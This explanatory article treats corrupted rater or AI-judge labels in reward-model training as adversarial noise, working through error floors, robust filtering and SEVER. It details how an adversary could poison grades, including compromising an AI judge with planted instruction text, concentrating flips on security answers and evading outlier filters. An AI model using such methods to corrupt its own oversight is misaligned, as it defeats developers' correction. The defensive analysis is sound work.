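# Learning from a Corrupted Minority of Labels as a Model of AI Oversight

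## What does it mean to treat flawed oversight as a corrupted minority of labels?

Learning theory is the mathematical study of how well a rule inferred from examples performs on new cases. In one of its older branches, theorists study how accurate a rule a learner can still find when an adversary controls a small fraction of the examples and the learner does not know which ones. Statisticians who work on robustness study the same problem for estimates such as an average. This work bears on AI oversight because developers train AI systems on judgements of their outputs, and some of those judgements are wrong. If the wrong judgements are a small share, the theorems may put a limit on the harm they do.

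### How judgements train a model

According to *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), most AI companies rely mainly on human preferences for safety training. The companies collect people's judgements of a language model's outputs and fine-tune the model to fit them. A rater may grade a single answer as acceptable or unacceptable, pick the better of two answers to the same question, or write the answer the model should have given.

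Demonstrations can train the model directly, by imitation. With grades and comparisons, developers usually first train a reward model, a second model that scores answers to questions. For comparisons, they commonly assume that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^(−gap)), where the gap is A's score minus B's. A gap of 2 means an 88% chance that the rater picks A. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

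The developer then uses the reward model in place of the raters to train the policy, which is the model in training, viewed as a rule for choosing outputs. The policy produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Because the reward model scores every answer the policy tries, not just the limited set that raters judge, a mistake it learned from a few grades can spread to many outputs.

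Some of the grades will be bad, for different reasons. A rater may carelessly click through the queue to meet a quota, or take a bribe to favour answers that mention some product. A confident tone and an invented citation may fool an honest, attentive rater who has no time to look the citation up; AISI starts from the premise that people cannot reliably judge AI behaviour in every situation. If the developer uses another AI system as the judge, someone may have compromised it by tampering with its training, or by planting text in an answer so that the judge follows the text as an instruction. In each case, the training data contain a grade that differs from the clean label, which is the grade that the intended standard of judgement would give.

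### The formal model

Suppose a developer takes 10,000 answers from a language model's logs and has raters mark each one acceptable or unacceptable. Of these grades, 300 are corrupted, and the developer does not know which. The corruption rate, written ε, is 3%.

In the theory, each input x (here a question together with its answer) comes from a probability distribution D, and a target rule c assigns it the clean label c(x). A clean sample consists of n inputs drawn from D and labelled by c. An adversary with budget ε then alters part of the sample, and the learner receives the result and outputs a rule h. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) defines the error of h as Pr[h(x) ≠ c(x)], the probability that h and c disagree on a fresh input from D. The same setup covers comparisons if x is a question with two answers and the label records which answer is better.

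This definition measures error against the clean labels. A reward model that reproduced all 10,000 recorded grades would still be wrong about 300 of those answers. One that matched the intended standard everywhere would appear to make 300 mistakes when scored against the recorded grades. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, stress that the learner has to predict well on the true distribution and is not asked to "fit the noise". Blanc notes that other authors score the learner against the corrupted labels, which is an easier test.

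The model also assumes independent sampling, meaning that no draw from D affects any other. If the developer numbers a million logged answers and picks each of the 10,000 with a fresh random number, the draws are independent. If she picks 100 users and takes 100 answers from each, the draws are not independent, because picking one user with an unusual hobby can add many answers about it at once.

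The usual standard of success is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner must output a rule with error at most a tolerance τ, whatever the distribution D and whichever rule in a given class is the target. (In the fixed-distribution variant, it need only succeed on one particular D.) *Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) gives the example of a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers from travellers whose luggage she has searched. If she is content to be right 80% of the time, τ is 0.2. If she wants to be 98% sure that one training period will be enough, δ is 0.02.

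Suppose she is choosing among N rules, one of which is exactly right. After (1/τ) ln(N/δ) searches, she can adopt any rule that agrees with every case so far. A rule with error above τ agrees with one random case with probability below 1 − τ, so it agrees with m independent cases with probability below (1 − τ)^m, which is at most e^(−τm). When m = (1/τ) ln(N/δ), this bound equals δ/N. There are fewer than N bad rules, so the chance that any of them agrees with every case is below δ. She needs 55 searches for 1,000 candidate rules and only 89 for a million.

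Many classes contain infinitely many rules, which makes ln N useless, so the VC dimension, d, takes its place. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For example, a rule of the form "acceptable if the answer has at least t words" can accept or reject any single answer, depending on t. But no t accepts an answer of 100 words and rejects one of 200, so d = 1. Adding an upper word limit raises d to 2, because the rule can then label those two answers in all four ways but cannot accept answers of 100 and 300 words while rejecting one of 200. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2026) restates the classical result that, with unlimited computing time, a class is PAC learnable exactly when d is finite. It adds that the same classes stay learnable under adversarial corruption, though only down to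 an error proportional to ε.

The official's procedure depends on correct labels. Angluin and Laird point out that a single wrong label may leave no rule in the class that agrees with every example. The standard fix is to choose the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples, which learning theorists call empirical risk minimisation.

### What the adversary may do

Concern about contaminated data predates machine learning. In a 1960 survey of sampling from contaminated distributions, John Tukey pointed out how badly some conventional procedures fail when data depart slightly from their assumptions. Huber (1992), in *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, a reprint of a 1964 paper, developed a theory for estimating the centre of a contaminated normal distribution and found "most robust" estimators that lie between the sample mean and the sample median. Valiant (1985), in *Learning Disjunction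 of Conjunctions*, introduced an adversary into the learning of rules, a year after he had defined PAC learning. In his model, each example independently has a fixed probability of being chosen by the adversary. He suspected that learning was possible only when the rate of such errors was very low. Kearns and Li, who first presented their work in 1988, proved bounds that confirm this, and remarked that their results would extend to a stronger adversary who may modify a fixed fraction of the sample in any manner. Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (1999), in *PAC Learning with Nasty Noise*, defined a separate model with a closely related adversary.

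The differences between these models are easier to see in an example. Suppose 2% of all answers contain a fabricated citation, including 200 of the 10,000 sampled answers, and every such answer fails the intended standard.

If 3% of labels are flipped at random, about 6 of the 200 get the wrong grade. Angluin and Laird show why a learner can cope with this. When the flip rate is ε, a rule whose true error is q disagrees with a share ε + q(1 − 2ε) of the labels on average. The correct rule therefore disagrees with 3% of them, and a rule with 10% error disagrees with 12.4%. With enough data, a learner can detect this difference. The argument works for any flip rate below one half.

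Huber contamination is harsher. Each example comes from the clean distribution with probability 1 − ε and, with probability ε, from another distribution that the adversary fixes in advance. Hopkins, Bahng and Zhang (2026) call this the additive mixture model in *Robust Statistics*. The adversary could put its whole share on answers with fabricated citations marked acceptable. About 300 of these would enter the sample, displacing clean examples at random. About 194 of the honest rejections would remain, so the learner would see fabricated citations approved more often than rejected.

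Malicious noise, Valiant's model, allows the same attack and lets the adversary adjust it along the way. In Kearns and Li's version, the adversary has unlimited computing power and knows the target rule, the distribution and the learner's internal state, but not future draws. It cannot choose which examples it gets to corrupt, whereas a nasty adversary can because it sees the whole sample first. The nasty adversary could remove all 200 honest rejections and add 300 false approvals, leaving the learner with no correctly graded fabricated citations. As Blanc, Huang and colleagues describe it, both adversaries add bad examples, but only the nasty one deletes good examples of its choice.

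In label-only corruption, the adversary can change labels but not inputs. Here it could mark all 200 fabricated citations acceptable and still have 100 changes left. The adversary can be oblivious or adaptive, a distinction that Blanc and Valiant (2025), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, draw for corruption in general. An oblivious adversary chooses how to corrupt the distribution before the sample is drawn, whereas an adaptive adversary sees the sample first. Oblivious label-only corruption is called agnostic noise, and the adaptive version is called nasty classification noise. The oblivious version is enough for the attack on fabricated citations, because the adversary can commit in advance to approving every fabricated citation, and this policy affects only 2% of the distribution.

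| Corruption model | What the adversary may change | What it sees | Who introduced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random label flips | Nothing by choice; each label flips independently with probability ε | Nothing | Angluin and Laird |
| Huber contamination | Each example comes, with probability ε, from one arbitrary distribution of its choosing | The clean distribution, but not the sample | Huber, after Tukey |
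| Malicious noise | Input and label of each example that chance hands over, with probability ε | The target, the distribution, the learner's state and the examples so far | Valiant |
| Label-only, oblivious (agnostic noise) | Labels only, on at most a share ε of the distribution | The target and the distribution, but not the sample | David Haussler; Michael Kearns, Robert Schapire and Linda Sellie (early 1990s) |
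| Label-only, adaptive (nasty classification noise) | Labels only, on an ε fraction that it selects | The whole sample | Bshouty and colleagues |
| Nasty noise (strong contamination) | Input and label, on an ε fraction that it selects | The whole sample, the target, the distribution and the learning algorithm | Bshouty and colleagues |

Malicious noise and label-only corruption are weaker cases of nasty noise, as Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2017) observe in *Learning Geometric Concepts with Nasty Noise*, so a learner that withstands nasty noise also withstands both of them. Researchers define the number of corrupted examples in slightly different ways. For Bshouty and colleagues it follows a binomial distribution, so in a sample of 10,000 at ε = 3% it averages 300, with a standard deviation of about 17. Diakonikolas and colleagues instead cap it at an ε fraction of the sample, which is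 closer to the running example's fixed 300.

The adversary represents the worst case and need not be a person with a plan, so a guarantee against it also covers milder errors. Hopkins and colleagues point out that an algorithm robust to strong contamination also works, up to constant factors, on unattacked data from a distribution slightly different from the one the statistician assumed. The same theorem can therefore cover a tired rater and a bribed one, provided their bad grades make up no more than a fraction ε of the data. ε must be below one half, at least for a learner that must commit to a single answer, because an adversary who controls half the data can make two different truths produce identical samples.

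Translated into oversight, the parts of the model line up as follows. Whether real errors behave this way is a separate, empirical matter.

| In the model | In oversight |
|---|---|
| Input x | A question with the model's answer, or with two answers to compare |
| Clean distribution D | The stream of questions and answers from which the developer draws items to grade |
| Target rule c | The intended standard of judgement |
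| Clean label c(x) | The grade or preference that this standard would give |
| Sample of size n | The 10,000 graded answers |
| Adversary | Whatever produces the bad grades: careless or bribed raters, answers that fool honest raters, a compromised AI judge |
| Corruption rate ε | The share of grades under its control: 300 in 10,000, or 3% |
| What the adversary sees | For one rater, their own queue; for an AI judge that grades everything, possibly the whole set |
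| Learner | The procedure that fits the reward model to the grades |
| Class of rules, with VC dimension d | The grading rules that the reward model is able to represent |
| Output rule h | The trained reward model, read as a rule for accepting or rejecting answers |
| Error on the clean distribution | The share of fresh answers on which the reward model departs from the intended standard |

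## How accurate can any learner be when a fraction ε of the labels is adversarial?

If the 3% of bad grades were random mistakes, a developer could overcome their effect by collecting more grades. Angluin and Laird showed that a rule with true error above τ would then disagree with the recorded grades more often than the correct rule does, by at least τ(1 − 2ε), so the learner only needs enough examples to distinguish this gap from chance.

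If the gap is s and there are N candidate rules, (2/s²) ln(2N/δ) examples are enough to keep the chance below δ that the correct rule looks worse than it is by half the gap, or that any bad rule looks better than it is by half the gap. The customs official with 1,000 candidate rules needed 55 searches when her records were perfect. If 3% of the records are wrong at random, 652 searches are enough by this formula. At 30% the number is about 3,600, and at 45% about 57,600. The number of searches rises steeply, but she can still reach any accuracy she wants.

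This argument fails when an adversary chooses where the errors fall. Random flips leave correct labels in the majority for every kind of case, but an adversary can concentrate all its errors on one kind until right and wrong labels are equally common there. Collecting more data then doesn't help, because half of the new labels for that kind of case are also wrong.

### Two rules that no data can separate

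Suppose two rules agree on every input except one, x\*, which the first rule rejects and the second accepts. Let x\* appear with probability 2ε, or 6% when ε is 3%. A sample of 10,000 graded answers then contains about 600 copies of x\*. Before any corruption, these copies all have the label "reject" if the first rule is the target and "accept" if the second is.

The adversary flips a fair coin for each copy of x\* and reverses the label on heads, which uses up its budget of about 300 changes. The learner now sees x\* about 300 times with each label, and the data have the same distribution under either target. The learner therefore can't tell which rule is the target, and under at least one of them it labels x\* wrongly at least half the time. Each time it does, its error is 2ε, because x\* makes up that share of all cases.

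Bshouty and colleagues proved this 2ε lower bound on error under nasty noise for every non-trivial class of rules. The coin-flipping adversary changes only labels and doesn't need to see the sample, so the bound also holds for label-only corruption, even by an oblivious adversary.

Under malicious noise the floor is lower, because the adversary can add false examples but cannot choose which honest ones to delete. Let x\* have probability μ. Honest copies arrive at rate (1 − ε)μ. The adversary always submits x\* with the wrong label, so false copies arrive at rate ε. The two labels are equally common when μ = ε/(1 − ε), which is 3.1% when ε is 3%. Kearns and Li proved this floor with a version of the same argument. They showed that a learner can get its error below τ only if the corruption rate is below τ/(1 + τ), so 90% accuracy requires a corruption rate below about 9%.

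Both floors hold for any sample size, as Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020) emphasise in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*. A developer who goes from 10,000 grades to 10 million, with 3% still under an adversary's control, cannot guarantee an error below 6%. The actual error may well be lower, since the floor describes the worst combination of target, distribution and adversary. The same paper also shows that a learner can guarantee an error below the floor when the data come from separate sources, the adversary controls only a minority of them, and each source supplies enough data.

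### What randomised predictions gain

The argument above assumes the learner gives a fixed verdict on x\*. A learner that outputs probabilities can accept x\* with probability one half. It is then wrong on x\* half the time under either target, so its expected error is ε instead of 2ε.

This is harder in general, when the learner isn't told which inputs are in dispute. *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* gave an algorithm that tolerates slightly more malicious noise than Kearns and Li's limit for fixed predictions. In 2026 Blanc found the best achievable error for each of the main adversarial models.

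| Corruption model | Floor for fixed predictions | At ε = 3% | Floor for randomised predictions | At ε = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random label flips | None | 0% | None | 0% |
| Malicious noise | ε/(1 − ε) | 3.1% | Half of ε/(1 − ε) | 1.5% |
| Label-only corruption | 2ε | 6% | ε | 3% |
| Nasty noise, input distribution unknown | 2ε | 6% | 1.5ε | 4.5% |
| Nasty noise, input distribution known | 2ε | 6% | ε | 3% |

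The last two rows differ because a nasty adversary can also distort how common each kind of input appears to be. A learner given the true frequencies can detect some of this distortion. Blanc shows that an untampered sample of unlabelled inputs is enough to do this. A developer who draws answers from her own logs already has such a sample if the adversary cannot alter the logs.

The halved error overstates what the learner has found out. A 50% prediction on 6% of the answers counts as 3% error, but the learner still doesn't know which verdict is right. The prediction is useful mainly because it marks the disputed answers, so the developer can have them regraded. Blanc also proves that when no single input is common, a fixed rule can match the randomised error by randomly rounding each input's probability to a permanent verdict. If the dispute is about fabricated citations, such a rule accepts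 an arbitrary half of them.

### The rule that disagrees least

For fixed predictions, the standard method of choosing the rule h that disagrees with the fewest labels reaches the floor in all three adversarial models. Suppose a nasty adversary has corrupted 300 of the 10,000 grades, and the class contains the target rule c.

1. The target c agrees with all 9,700 untouched grades, so it disagrees with at most 300 of the recorded grades.
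2. The learner chose h for having the fewest disagreements, so h also disagrees with at most 300.
3. On the original sample, h is therefore wrong on at most 300 of the untouched examples. It may also be wrong on all 300 examples that the adversary replaced. The total is at most 600 out of 10,000, or 2ε.

Malicious noise removes honest examples at random, so the remaining 9,700 are a fair sample from D. The rule h is wrong on at most 300 of them, which is 3.1%, or ε/(1 − ε). The learner need not know ε or the type of adversary, but it may need an impractical amount of computing time because finding the best rule is intractable for some classes.

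These bounds concern the sample, but the developer cares about fresh answers. A rule may look good on a sample partly because the learner used that sample to choose it. Theorists address this with uniform convergence, which means that, with high probability, every rule in the class simultaneously has a sample error close to its true error. For N rules, ln(N/δ)/(2τ²) clean draws are enough to ensure, with probability at least 1 − δ, that no rule's true error exceeds its sample error by more than τ.

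With a million rules, δ = 0.02 and 10,000 grades, τ is 3.0%, so the learner's error is guaranteed to be at most 9.0%. With a million grades, τ falls to 0.3% and the limit falls to 6.3%, but no number of grades can bring it below 6%.

For an infinite class, the VC dimension d replaces ln N, and the learner needs on the order of d/τ² examples to come within τ of the floor. A richer class of rules therefore requires more data but doesn't change the floor. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* shows that under malicious noise the minimum-disagreement learner can need at least dτ/Δ² examples, up to a constant, where τ is now the total error it aims for and Δ is the distance between ε and τ/(1 + τ). For a fixed τ, halving Δ therefore quadruples this lower bound.

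The upper bound is hard to apply to real reward models. The VC dimension of a neural network grows with the number of its parameters, so for a network with billions of parameters and 10,000 grades, the bound on sampling error exceeds 100%. Such a network can fit every recorded grade, including the bad ones. It may still do well on fresh answers, but the theorem doesn't imply that it will. The lower bound on error still applies to these networks because it holds for every learner.

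The floor does depend on d in one setting, where the learner sees only acceptable examples, as when a model imitates demonstrations. Kearns and Li measured error separately on acceptable and unacceptable inputs, and proved that such a learner can reliably keep both error rates below τ only if ε is less than τ/(d − 1). With d = 11 and ε = 3%, it cannot reliably keep both below 30%. This is because the adversary can insert one unacceptable kind of answer about as often as each of several acceptable kinds appears, and without any rejections in the data, the learner cannot tell which kind is unacceptable.

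### When no rule in the class is perfect

So far we have assumed that the class contains a rule that matches the intended standard exactly, but a reward model may have no setting that does. For this case, Konstantinov and colleagues use the usual definition of success, which requires the learner's error to be within τ of the error of the best rule in the class.

Let β be the error of that best rule. The best rule disagrees with about a fraction β of the clean sample, so it disagrees with at most about β + ε of the corrupted one. The rule h does no worse on the corrupted sample, and changing the corrupted examples back adds at most another ε to its disagreement. The error of h is therefore at most about β + 2ε, plus sampling error. If the best available reward model disagrees with the intended standard on 5% of answers, the guarantee at ε = 3% becomes 11%, plus sampling error.

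The developer also loses a check on ε when the class may not contain the intended standard. Suppose every rule in the class disagrees with at least 800 of the 10,000 recorded grades. If the class contains the standard, at least 800 grades must be bad, and the assumption of 3% is false. Without that guarantee, the developer cannot tell from the count alone whether the disagreements come from bad grades or from the limits of the reward model.

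### Where the errors fall

All these guarantees bound the average error over D. Kearns and Li point out that a learner may in effect ignore cases that are very unlikely to appear in training, because they add almost nothing to its error. An adversary can exploit the fact that these rare cases count for so little.

Suppose that 300 of the 10,000 answers, or 3%, concern security, for example whether a piece of code exposes passwords. A nasty adversary, or one that can only change labels, reverses all 300 of those grades. If the class contains a rule that is wrong about every security answer and right about everything else, that rule fits all 10,000 recorded grades. The minimum-disagreement learner would choose it over the correct rule, which disagrees with 300 of them. The resulting reward model has an error of 3%, half of what the theorem permits, but it is wrong about every security answer.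 A malicious adversary can do the same, since its 300 false security grades would outnumber the roughly 291 honest ones that remain.

If a category makes up a share w of all answers, the error within it can be as high as the overall error divided by w. Security answers make up 3% of the total, so to guarantee at most 10% error on them, the developer needs an overall error of at most 0.3%. With a floor of 2ε, that allows at most 15 bad grades in 10,000, and fewer once sampling error is included. An error on a single answer barely changes the average, so the guarantee doesn't protect against an adversary who wants the learner to get one chosen answer wrong.

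The developer could instead collect a separate sample of security answers and apply the theorem to it. The floor would then be twice the corruption rate among the grades in that sample. This helps only if that rate is also low, and it could be far above 3% if raters miss security flaws most often.

### Correct labels that mislead

An adversary can harm a learner without giving any false grades. *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions* (Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty, 2026) studies an adversary that looks at n clean examples and then adds any number of inputs, all correctly labeled. The learner receives the shuffled mixture, but its error is still measured on fresh draws from D. A developer creates a similar situation if she studies the grades collected so far and then commissions more on topics she chooses, and an audit of individual grades would find nothing wrong.

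Such additions can greatly increase the error of a learner that is close to optimal on clean data. The one-inclusion graph algorithm predicts the label of a new input by listing every way the class can label it together with the training inputs. If both labels for the new input are consistent with the known labels, a tie-breaking rule chooses between them. The rule ensures that if each of the n + 1 inputs were treated as the new one in turn, the algorithm would mislabel at most d of them. With clean data, the new input is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so the expected error is at most d/(n + 1).

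This symmetry breaks when the added examples depend on the clean sample. Larsen and colleagues construct a case with d = 1 and n added examples in which the algorithm's expected error is 1/4. The original bound still holds if the adversary must choose the added examples without seeing the sample.

Learners that train several rules on parts of the data and take a majority vote are less affected. Their error can still rise from the order of d/n to the order of d ln(n/d)/n, and for the best-known versions a constant number of added examples is enough to cause this. With d = 10 and n = 10,000, the extra factor ln(n/d) is about 7.

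The minimum-disagreement learner's error bound, also of the order of d ln(n/d)/n, holds however many examples the adversary adds. When all labels are correct, this learner outputs a rule that agrees with the whole dataset, including the n clean examples. Uniform convergence over those n examples then bounds the rule's error. Larsen and colleagues leave open whether any learner can achieve d/n against this adversary.

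The argument works because correctly graded additions never count against the target rule, though they can count against an imperfect one. Suppose a developer has only two rules. One is wrong on 5% of answers, all of them medical, and the other is wrong on 20%, none of them medical. On 10,000 clean grades, they make about 500 and 2,000 mistakes, so she picks the first. If someone adds 2,000 correctly graded medical answers that the first rule gets wrong, its count rises to about 2,500 while the second's stays at about 2,000. The minimum-disagreement learner now picks the rule with four times the error, although every grade is correct.

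## Can an efficient algorithm reach these guarantees?

The minimum-disagreement learner reaches the error floor, but finding the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels can take far too long. Although a computer can check a million candidate rules one at a time, there are too many ways to weight 10,000 features to check them all. Theorists call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube.

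Researchers have found efficient algorithms for estimating an average from corrupted data. These algorithms are relevant to training because each training step averages over examples. For learning rules from corrupted labels, whether an efficient algorithm can reach these guarantees depends heavily on the assumptions about the inputs.

### Averages in many coordinates

When the data have a single coordinate, the median solves the problem. One outlier can move the mean any distance, but it moves the median only to a neighbouring data point. If the clean values follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and 3% of the data are outliers on one side, the median shifts by about 0.04, however far out the outliers are.

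Now let each data point be a list of p = 10,000 numbers, such as a numerical summary of one answer. Suppose the coordinates of a clean point are independent, and each follows a bell curve with variance 1. Their covariance matrix, the table of variances and covariances, is then the identity matrix. A typical clean point lies about 100 from the mean, because its 10,000 squared deviations average about 1 and so add up to about 10,000, whose square root is 100.

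The adversary places its outliers one unit above the true mean in every coordinate. Like the genuine points, they lie 100 from the mean, so distance can't distinguish them, and no single coordinate looks unusual. Yet they shift the ordinary mean by 0.03 in every coordinate, a total distance of 3.

Taking the median of each coordinate is no better. Each median is off by about 0.04, and over 10,000 coordinates these errors combine to about 3.9. The survey *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) gives a worst-case error of order ε√p for this estimator. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data, can do equally badly.

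The Tukey median is a point that lies near the middle of the data along every direction, not just along the p coordinate axes. For bell-shaped data, its error is of order ε, whatever p is. But computing it is NP-hard in general, so an efficient method would also solve a large family of problems that researchers believe are intractable.

Before 2016, the known efficient estimators could tolerate only a share of outliers that shrinks as p grows. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2019), the full version of a 2016 conference paper, gave the first efficient estimators whose error doesn't depend on p. Also in 2016, Lai, Rao and Vempala independently found a method whose error grows only with the square root of log p.

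### The filter algorithm

The outliers in the example have ordinary lengths, but they all lie in the same direction. The filter algorithm searches for such a direction.

1. Compute the mean and the covariance matrix of the current data.
2. Find the direction in which the data vary most (the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix).
3. If the variance in that direction is no higher than clean data could produce, stop and return the mean.
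4. Otherwise, score each point by its squared distance from the mean along that direction, remove or down-weight the points with the highest scores, and return to step 1.

In the example, step 2 finds the diagonal along which all coordinates increase together. Clean points have variance 1 along it. The outliers are 3% of the data and lie 100 from the true mean, which adds 0.03 × 0.97 × 100² = 291 to the variance, for a total of about 292. Almost every clean point lies within 5 of the true mean along this diagonal, so one round can remove all the outliers and hardly any clean data.

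A cautious adversary puts outliers closer in, where they overlap with clean points, so step 4 removes some of both. One version of the step draws a random threshold between zero and the highest score and deletes every point above it. If the outliers account for at least half the total score, this deletes at least as many outliers as clean points on average. Diakonikolas and Kane show that, with probability at least two-thirds, the algorithm then never removes more than a small multiple of ε of the clean data.

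The filter doesn't have to find every outlier. Outliers scattered in random directions may be impossible to tell from clean points, but their effects on the mean largely cancel out.

### Why outliers that move the mean inflate the variance

The proof requires the clean sample to be stable. This means that after any ε fraction of the sample is deleted, the remaining points have, in every direction, a mean within ρ of the true mean and a variance within ρ²/ε of 1, where ρ is a small number. The definition allows for deletions because a nasty adversary removes clean points of its choice.

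Divide the corrupted data into the surviving clean points, a share 1 − ε, and the outliers, a share ε. Let L be the distance between the means of these two groups. Along the line that joins the two means, the variance of all the data together is

(1 − ε) × (variance of clean points) + ε × (variance of outliers) + ε(1 − ε)L².

Stability keeps the first term close to 1, and the second cannot be negative. When the filter stops, the total is at most 1 + λ for some small λ, so the third term is at most of order λ + ρ²/ε. The outliers shift the mean by εL, which is therefore at most of order √(ελ) + ρ.

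The outliers must therefore add about m²/ε to the variance to move the mean by a distance m. When ε is 3%, a shift of 0.3 adds about 3, which is easy to detect, but a shift of 0.06 adds only about 0.1. An adversary can change the variance by a similar amount just by deleting extreme clean points, so the filter cannot rely on a signal that small.

The size of ρ depends on how extreme the clean data can be. Deleting the top 3% of a bell curve moves its mean by about 0.07 standard deviations. For data with tails no heavier than a bell curve's, ρ is of order ε√log(1/ε), or about 0.06 at ε = 3% before constants, and the filter's error is of the same order. If the adversary can only add points, a more elaborate filter reaches order ε. The sample must have on the order of p/ε² points, which is 11 million in the example.

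The guarantee is weaker if the statistician knows only that the variance is at most 1 in every direction. Suppose 3% of the clean points lie 5.8 away in one direction and the rest lie at zero. The variance is about 1, and the distant points contribute 0.17 to the mean. If the adversary deletes them, no algorithm can detect that they existed. The best possible error is therefore of order √ε, and a version of the filter achieves it.

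| Estimator | Worst-case error | At p = 10,000 and ε = 3%, before constants | Efficient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean | Unlimited | Unlimited | Yes |
| Coordinate-wise median, bell-shaped data | Order ε√p | 3 | Yes |
| Tukey median, bell-shaped data | Order ε | 0.03 | No |
| Filter, tails like a bell curve's | Order ε√log(1/ε) | 0.06 | Yes |
| Filter, variance at most 1 | Order √ε | 0.17 | Yes |

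These estimators also work on data where extreme values occur naturally, without an adversary. *Heavy-tailed Estimation is Easier than Adversarial Contamination* (Cherapanamjeri and Lee, 2025) proves that any estimator robust to an adversary is also robust to such heavy-tailed data, provided the examples are independent.

The filter also works in practice, with some tuning. In *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018) tested it on synthetic data with 100 to 400 coordinates and 10% outliers. Its error was almost as low as that of the mean of the clean points, while the errors of the ordinary mean and the geometric median grew with the number of coordinates. But a direct implementation of the original algorithm often removed no outliers. They had to adjust the threshold until the filter discarded roughly an ε fraction of the data, which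 requires an estimate of ε.

They also added false points to genetic data from 1,387 Europeans. The filter removed most of the false points, but it also removed the data of some real people, particularly those from Eastern Europe and Turkey. Only four people in the dataset were from Turkey. A developer who filters graded answers similarly risks removing honest grades on rare topics.

### From averages to training

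A training algorithm adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its loss, which measures how badly the model fits the examples. At each step it computes a gradient for every example, a list with one number per parameter that shows how the loss on that example would change if that parameter increased. It then averages the gradients and moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the average loss. An adversary who controls 3% of the examples also controls 3% of the gradients, so the algorithm is estimating a mean from corrupted data, and p is now the number of parameters.

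In *Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation* (2018), Prasad, Suggala and colleagues replace the average gradient at each training step with a robust estimate. They prove that training tolerates the estimate's remaining error if the loss on the clean distribution is smooth and strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point.

The SEVER algorithm (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) applies the filter less often. It fully trains a model, computes each example's gradient at the final parameters, and finds the direction in which these gradients vary most. It then removes the examples whose gradients lie furthest out along that direction, retrains on the rest, and repeats.

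SEVER's guarantee assumes that, at every parameter setting, the clean gradients have variance at most σ² in every direction. Under this assumption, SEVER returns parameters at which the average clean gradient has length at most of order σ√ε. For a convex loss, this means the loss is close to its minimum.

The bound is weak for classifiers. With the logistic loss, a standard choice, the excess loss may be of order ε^(1/4), which is about 0.42 at ε = 3%, ignoring constant factors. A classifier that always predicts a probability of 50% has a logistic loss of only 0.69.

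In experiments, SEVER did much better than this bound suggests. The team trained a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, on 4,137 emails to recognise spam. It misclassified 3% of test emails when the training data were clean. With 1% poisoned examples, the worst error across all attacks was 7.3% for SEVER and between 13.4% and 20.5% for the alternatives. On a drug-discovery dataset with 10% corruption, the mean squared error was 1.42 for SEVER and 1.51 to 2.33 for the alternatives, compared with 1.23 without corruption.

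With 3% poisoned emails, SEVER's error rose as high as 13.5%. Six of 48 attacks got past it because the trained classifier fit some of the poisoned labels, so those examples had zero gradient. They stood out only after SEVER had removed other outliers and retrained. A third round of filtering brought the error to at most 7.4% on all six attacks. The conditions favoured SEVER, since the team used the true ε to decide how many examples to remove and tuned the models on clean data.

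One alternative to SEVER was to delete the examples with the highest loss. This is similar to a developer dropping the grades that differ most from her reward model's predictions. On synthetic data, the most effective attack on this defence raised its error above 30% with only 1.5% outliers, while SEVER's error stayed close to the clean error of 5.8%. Coordinated outliers pull the model towards themselves, so they often have a lower loss than clean examples.

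Filtering can also improve older methods. In linear regression, where the label is a number, one example with an extreme input can make the error of classical robust methods arbitrarily large. *Robust regression with covariate filtering* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2021) shows that filtering the inputs before applying these methods brings the error close to the best possible when the clean inputs have a known covariance.

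### Learning a halfspace from corrupted labels

A halfspace is a rule that gives each feature of an input a weight, adds up the weighted features, and accepts the input if the total exceeds a threshold. A developer learns a halfspace if she freezes a language model and trains only a final layer to accept or reject answers. Linear programming quickly finds weights that agree with every example when the labels are clean, but when some labels are bad, finding the halfspace that disagrees with the fewest examples is NP-hard.

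*Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (Daniely, 2015) gives evidence that a learner cannot get around this by outputting some other kind of rule. Suppose some halfspace matches all but a fraction ε of the recorded labels, where ε can be any small constant. Under an assumption described below, no efficient learner can guarantee an error noticeably below 50% on those labels. When ε is 3%, recorded and clean labels differ on at most 3% of cases, so no efficient learner can guarantee much less than 47% error on the clean labels. With unlimited computing time, the lowest error a learner can guarantee there is 6%.

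Daniely's assumption concerns large systems of equations, each specifying whether the number of ones among K chosen variables is odd or even. If all the equations are consistent, Gaussian elimination solves them quickly. Daniely assumes that when a small share are wrong, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the system from a random one, in which about half the equations fail whatever values the variables take. He turns these systems into labelled examples, so that a halfspace almost fits the labels from a nearly consistent system, while those from a random system are coin flips. An efficient learner that did better than guessing on nearly consistent systems could therefore be used to distinguish them from random ones, which the assumption rules out.

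In *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems*, Tiegel (2022) reaches a similar conclusion by assuming that the lattice problems cryptographers use as a basis for encryption are computationally hard. He notes that efficient learning is possible when the share of bad labels is of order (log p)/p, where p is the number of features. For 10,000 features, this is about 9 in 10,000, ignoring constant factors.

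### What assumptions about the inputs make possible

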